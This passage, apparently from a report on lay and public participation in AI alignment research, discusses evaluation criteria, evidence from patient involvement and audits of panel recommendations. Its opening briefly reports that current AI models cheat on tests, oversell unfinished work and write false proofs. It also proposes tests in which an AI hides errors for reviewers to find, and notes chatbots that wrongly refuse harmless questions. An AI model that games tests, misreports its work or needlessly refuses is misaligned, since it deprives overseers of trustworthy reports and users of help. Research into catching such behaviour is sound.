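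Much of this is prediction. Bowkis and colleagues point to current models that cheat on tests, oversell unfinished work and write convincing but false proofs, but say people can catch many of these errors fairly easily. Human scientists have also made the same mistakes as one another. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because they might discover it only after a company has released a dangerous model.

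Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the later stages of automation, human researchers will resemble a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. The researchers would set the general direction and assess work they had not done and might not fully understand. Lay reviewers already have to assess such work, so methods that help them could help specialists later.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could test this. In one, researchers would take a task that experts can judge but other people can't, give the non-experts help, and see whether their answers move closer to the experts'. The help might be breaking a hard question into easier ones, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides. In another, one team would have an AI hide errors in a set of papers while a second team tried to find them. An organisation that runs lay panels could include such trials in its work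 to learn how far to trust its reviewers.

Automation would affect lay people's part in the six decisions less than the specialists' part. The definition of harm would stay fully open to lay people, because whether a wrongful refusal hurts a patient doesn't depend on who ran the experiment. They would also need to watch for new measures of harmlessness, which agents may begin to invent. A panel could look at a sample of the answers a new measure rates as harmless and say whether it agrees with the ratings.

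Members of the public could still help choose which problems to fund, although the specialists advising them would be less certain about what is feasible. The public could also still weigh a dangerous experiment's possible harm against the knowledge gained. Independent testers can try to break out of a sealed network without understanding the theory behind the experiment. A panel could not decide whether to publish each paper because there would be too many, but it could set the rules for publication.

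The standard of evidence and the safety claim behind a release would be the hardest parts to open to lay reviewers. Lay people could not check the claim, and specialists might not be able to either. If no human could follow the argument for a model's safety, somebody would still have to decide whether to rely on it and release the model. A panel might accept such an argument for a chatbot that suggests recipes but reject it for an agent that runs a power station. Specialists would have no special authority over that decision, because they would also be taking the argument on trust.

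## Judging whether outside involvement changed anything

A company can truthfully report that a panel of 40 people spent four weekends discussing its research, even if it had already decided what to do. Attendance figures show only that the meetings took place. An evaluator needs other evidence to judge whether the organisers ran the meetings well and whether the company then did anything differently, and has to arrange for much of it before the panel meets.

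### Nine criteria

In 2000 Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for evaluating public participation. They looked mainly at how the organisers ran the exercise, because it is hard to tell whether a panel reached the right answer. Five acceptance criteria cover whether the wider public would have reason to accept the exercise, and four process criteria cover whether participants could do the job well. The questions and evidence in this table adapt all nine criteria to a panel on alignment research.

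| Criterion | Question to ask | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness (acceptance) | Do the members resemble the people the decision will affect? | Members' ages, education and earlier opinions of AI, next to figures for the population |
| Independence (acceptance) | Could the laboratory steer the result? | Contracts showing who hired the facilitators and who approved the briefing |
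| Early involvement (acceptance) | Was the decision still open when the panel met? | The dates on which the laboratory fixed the study's design and budget |
| Influence (acceptance) | Did the laboratory act differently because of the verdict? | Its plans from before the panel, next to its later decisions |
| Transparency (acceptance) | Can an outsider follow how the panel reached its verdict? | The published briefing, witness list, votes and reply |
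| Resources (process) | Did members have the information, experts and time they needed? | A log of what members asked for and what they got |
| Task definition (process) | Did everyone agree on what the panel was deciding? | Descriptions of the task that members and staff wrote separately on the first day |
| Structured decision-making (process) | Can members explain how they got from the evidence to the verdict? | Successive drafts, with reasons for the changes |
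| Cost-effectiveness (process) | Would a cheaper method have done as well? | Full costs, and the results of a simple survey on the same question |

An exercise can do well on some of the nine criteria and badly on others. The Cambridge board on recombinant DNA would score highly for influence, since its advice became law, but poorly for representativeness, since one official picked its members. Averaging the scores would hide that difference.

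Rowe et al. (2008) describe how evaluators turned the criteria into measuring instruments for GM Nation?, a debate that the British government sponsored in 2003 on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and most of them opposed the crops. A separate survey of a representative sample found many more undecided people, which an evaluator could not have learned from the number of replies alone.

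Influence was harder to judge. In March 2004 the government ruled out modified beet and oilseed rape and approved one modified maize, with conditions. It mainly cited farm trials that had measured the crops' effects on wildlife. The public's hostility may have made ministers more cautious, but we can't tell from the decision alone. In an earlier paper on such problems, Rowe et al. (2005) separate disagreements about what makes an exercise good from the practical difficulty of measuring how good it is.

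People can enjoy a well-run weekend that changes nothing, so asking participants whether they enjoyed themselves is easy but doesn't show whether they had any influence. Organisations' assessments of themselves have a similar weakness. Public Voices in AI's *How to build the AI-enabled society* describes a framework and workbook that organisations can use to examine their approach to participation. It could help a laboratory plan a panel, but the laboratory shouldn't be the only judge of how open it is to influence.

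### What patient involvement has changed

The best measurements come from medicine, where many clinical trials struggle to find enough participants. *Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention* (Crocker, Ricci-Cabello and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies of whether involving patients and other lay people helps trials recruit. Its main analysis used seven randomised studies, in which lay people mostly helped to write, test or present the information patients receive before deciding whether to join.

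Involvement multiplied the odds of enrolling by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.34). The odds are the number of people who enrol divided by the number who don't. If 100 out of 1,000 patients would normally enrol, the odds are 100/900, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.16 gives 0.129, which corresponds to about 114 patients. Involvement would therefore add about 14 patients, with a confidence interval from 1 to 30.

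Even this small gain may not be entirely due to the lay people. In one study, specialists in writing and graphic design had improved the leaflet before members of the public tested it. Only one of the seven studies tested lay involvement on its own. In that study, Gulf War veterans edited the information sheet for a trial of treatments for veterans' illnesses, and enrolment did not change significantly.

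When Crocker and colleagues added 12 studies that were not randomised, the pooled odds ratio rose to 1.87, but the results varied widely between studies. In Arizona, Catholic church partners designed a recruitment strategy for a diabetes prevention trial among Mexican Americans, and the odds of enrolling were more than 13 times as high as with the researchers' own strategies. In Michigan, churches tried to recruit African Americans with diabetes and did worse than the health system, perhaps because people didn't want their congregation to know about their illness. Both studies had a high risk of bias.

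Across all 19 studies, involvement seemed to help much more when at least one lay person had lived with the condition (an odds ratio of 3.14, compared with 1.07 when none had). This gives some support for seeking out affected people instead of relying on a random sample. But the studies differed in many other ways, and Crocker and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

Higher enrolment is also not always an improvement. Lay people help patients to choose when they make a trial's leaflet clearer, but if they make it more persuasive, some patients may enrol who would be wiser not to. Similarly, a panel might make the public more willing to accept an alignment laboratory's research without changing the research.

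A narrow measure can also miss benefits. Crocker and colleagues note that patients who join early sometimes lead researchers to abandon a trial. If the trial's question mattered to nobody, this may be the most useful thing the patients could have done, but an enrolment rate would not reflect it.

### Effects on the choice of research

In hundreds of exercises, patients and the public have said what researchers should study, but very few people have measured whether researchers then studied those topics. Crocker and colleagues found no study of how enrolment or retention changed when patients helped to develop a trial's question or design the trial.

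The evidence on funding is a little better. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review of attempts to improve how funders judge applications, treats PCORI's first funding round as a sign that patients and stakeholders influenced awards. That round had no comparison group. The review also reports that patients and stakeholders seemed to score more harshly than the scientists, and that reviewers perceived a "hierarchy" among themselves.

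Funders' own accounts are usually more positive. *Steps to meaningful involvement*, from ARC KSS, a regional health research body in south-east England, reports that staff greatly value having public members on funding panels because these members make sure that projects suit local health concerns. The staff are well placed to notice this, but their impression doesn't show which awards would have gone elsewhere without the public members.

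*Evaluating Process and Outcomes of Public Involvement*, a rapid systematic review from 2025, notes that many British funders first encouraged public involvement in applied health research and now require it. Evaluation has not kept up. Lammons et al. (2025) reviewed the measured effects of involvement and called for more robust evaluation. Nissen, Wettergren Karlsson and Nørgaard (2025), in *Evaluation Tools for Patient and Public Involvement (PPI) in Health Research*, note that researchers have complained of a lack of robust tools. *Conducting Patient-Oriented Research in Pediatric Populations* found little published work even on how to involve patients in reviewing grants.

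A funder could measure the effect of outside involvement on its agenda with little extra effort. In a James Lind Alliance workshop, about 15 questions narrowly miss the Top 10. Suppose that after five years, researchers have won money to study five of the Top 10 (50%) and three of the other 15 (20%). Part of the gap may exist because patients and funders happened to like the same questions. Comparing only the questions ranked just above and just below the cutoff would reduce this problem, but one workshop has too few of them, so the comparison would need results from many partnerships.

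### Participation for show

If nobody measures the effect of an exercise, an organisation can hold one for the publicity. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", in which the language of participation hides who does the work and who holds the power. They describe three forms of participation:

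- **Work:** people supply labour or data, often without pay or even without knowing it. Someone who clicks on photographs to prove that she isn't a robot may also be labelling images for an AI system.
- **Consultation:** an organisation asks people for their views in a short project, then goes on without them.
- **Justice:** people have a lasting partnership with the designers, from which both sides benefit. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that in this form, communities help to decide whether a model should exist at all.

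Sloane and colleagues point out that when cities require workshops before approving a building project, the workshops can end up being held only for show, with experts ignoring the results. The same might happen if a funder required a citizens' panel for every alignment grant. The paper is an argument illustrated with examples, and it doesn't estimate how often participation is only for show.

For *Going public*, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI laboratories. One interviewee, at a large company, recalled a project in which the team was told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described a pattern in which a company talks to a few Black people, hears that a product is fine, and declares itself fair.

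Most interviewees listed methods they had heard of but not used. When their companies consulted outsiders, they generally chose experts. Several obstacles would hinder even a company acting in good faith. Participation was expensive, few staff knew how to do it, and nobody was clearly responsible for it. One interviewee wanted to do more but thought work such as making language models truthful would take priority, so alignment research can compete with participation for resources. Companies also had little reason to publish what they had learned, and one interviewee said details of their methods might count as intellectual property.

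The sample was small, and the "different answer" remark is one person's memory of one project. Many interviewees were already interested in participation, so it was probably even rarer among their colleagues. The interviews also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI ran most of their public exercises.

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, criticised OpenAI's Democratic Inputs grants on similar grounds. It called the grantees' role "purely advisory" and argued that the programme looked like market research because it had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. The description of the role as advisory seems right, since the grants paid for experiments and gave nobody a vote. The comparison with market research depends partly on OpenAI's motives, which are harder to establish. An evaluator can leave motives aside and ask whether the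 opposite answer from participants would have changed any decision.

### What a company owes in return for advice

Advice can change a decision even when the recipient is free to refuse it, as it did when Denver's planners listened to residents about their local shops. This is more likely if the organisation must give a reasoned reply.

Suppose a panel asks a laboratory to publish how often its medical chatbot refuses harmless questions. A reasoned reply would be, "We will publish the figure in March. Our raters and doctors currently disagree on a third of the refusals, so any number we gave now would be misleading." The panel can check whether the disagreement is real and whether the figure appears in March. "We take needless refusals very seriously" would not be a reasoned reply, because it gives the panel no reason or date to check.

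British rules for listed companies use a similar method, called "comply or explain". A company may depart from parts of the corporate governance code if it tells its shareholders why. Some companies have given stock phrases as their reasons, so an organisation that promises reasons to a panel should also let the panel say publicly whether it finds them adequate.

Companies have a fair reason to keep the final decision. If a chatbot's advice injures someone, the victim can sue the company and a regulator may fine it, but the 40 volunteers who recommended a looser rule will almost certainly not be sued or fined. Directors also still have their legal duties, however a panel votes. This justifies letting a company veto recommendations that would be unlawful to follow or that it reasonably believes to be dangerous.

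Legal responsibility doesn't justify a company ignoring the panel, because the company usually pays for only part of the harm it causes. The company can also write down its grounds for a veto in advance, as the second of the Democracy Levels requires, and still keep all the control it needs to obey the law.

### An audit of 20 recommendations

Suppose the laboratory with the medical chatbot convenes a panel on how to test for harmful answers, and the panel makes 20 recommendations. Six months later, the laboratory announces that it has accepted 12 of them.

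Before the panel met, the laboratory gave an outside evaluator a dated list of everything it already planned to do. Eight of the 12 accepted recommendations are on that list, so at most four of the 20 recommendations, or 20%, can count as changes the panel brought about.

| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Credit to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and already planned | 8 | None |
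| Accepted, and not already planned | 4 | Up to 4 |
| Rejected, with a reason that answers the panel's | 5 | None, though the panel got a proper hearing |
| Rejected without a reason | 3 | None |

Four is an upper limit because the laboratory might have thought of some of these changes itself. The evaluator can estimate how many. If the laboratory usually adopts one in ten new suggestions from its own staff within six months, it would probably have adopted about 1.2 of the panel's 12 unplanned recommendations anyway. It adopted four, so the best estimate is that the panel caused about three changes. This estimate is rough because the panel's ideas may be easier or harder to adopt than the staff's.

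The panel may also have affected the eight existing plans. For example, a manager might have spared one of them from budget cuts because the panel had publicly supported it. The evaluator should record such an effect separately, and only if a budget or an email shows that the plan was in danger. Otherwise the laboratory could claim that the panel had "strengthened" all eight plans.

Recommendations also differ in importance. Three of the four new ones might concern the wording of a report, while the fourth leads the laboratory to test the chatbot on parents' questions about drug doses. Panel members could mark the five recommendations that matter most to them before they learn the laboratory's reply, and the evaluator could report on those first. A year later, someone should check whether the laboratory has done what it agreed to.

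None of this is possible unless the right records exist before the first meeting:

- the dated list of plans, in which every item has a budget, a deadline and a person responsible for it
- the current version of the study's design, including its definition of harm and its standard of evidence
- the exact question for the panel, and a statement of how much power its answer will have
- the panel members' own opinions, so that the evaluator can see whether discussion changed them
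- the name of the person who must reply, and the date by which they must do so
- a log for recording money spent and hours worked.

Requiring a budget and a deadline for each plan stops a laboratory from making the panel look useless by listing every idea its staff have ever mentioned. A laboratory might instead leave real plans off the list so that the panel appears to have inspired them, so the evaluator should compare the list with internal budgets and meeting notes. The list can stay confidential until the panel has reported, because members who saw it might repeat it.

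### Signs of failure, and what an exercise costs

An exercise often shows signs of failure before anyone can audit it. The clearest sign is that nobody at the laboratory can name a decision that the panel might change. Another is that the laboratory announces the study's result, or fixes its budget, while the panel is still meeting. If organisers reword the question after hearing an unwelcome answer, or recruit a new group and ask again, they should have to explain why in public.

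Complete agreement is also suspicious. If a laboratory accepts all 20 of a panel's recommendations, the briefing probably steered members towards things the laboratory already wanted to do, though the panel may have been unusually persuasive. Panel members may be the first to notice this steering. *Evaluating a grant development public involvement funding scheme* notes that members of the public who help with health research applications often feel they are there to "rubber stamp" them. Researchers often have no money for involvement until they win the grant, and by then they have made most of the important choices.

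The cost of citizens' assemblies varies widely. Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or roughly £4,700 for each of its 110 members. France's climate convention, with 150 members and more meetings, cost more than €5 million. A panel as expensive as the British one would use just under 2% of a £27 million fund like the Alignment Project. Forty people discussing one laboratory's definition of harm should cost much less than a national assembly.

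Involvement can also save money. Only two of the studies that Crocker and colleagues reviewed reported the cost of recruiting each participant, and only one of them found a saving. In the first, recruiting through local contacts cost $23 a person, compared with $11 for a method without lay involvement. In the second, women already taking part in a health study recruited their husbands for $59 each, while letters to people on commercial mailing lists cost $259 for each man who enrolled.

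Published budgets tend to leave out the time researchers spend helping with the briefing, answering questions and writing the reply. If five researchers each spend ten days on a panel, that is 50 working days, or nearly a quarter of one person's working year. Suppose the panel on the medical chatbot cost £200,000, including this time, and caused three changes. Each change then cost about £67,000. That would be a lot to pay for a clearer chart in a report, but very little for a test that stopped the chatbot from telling parents the wrong dose.
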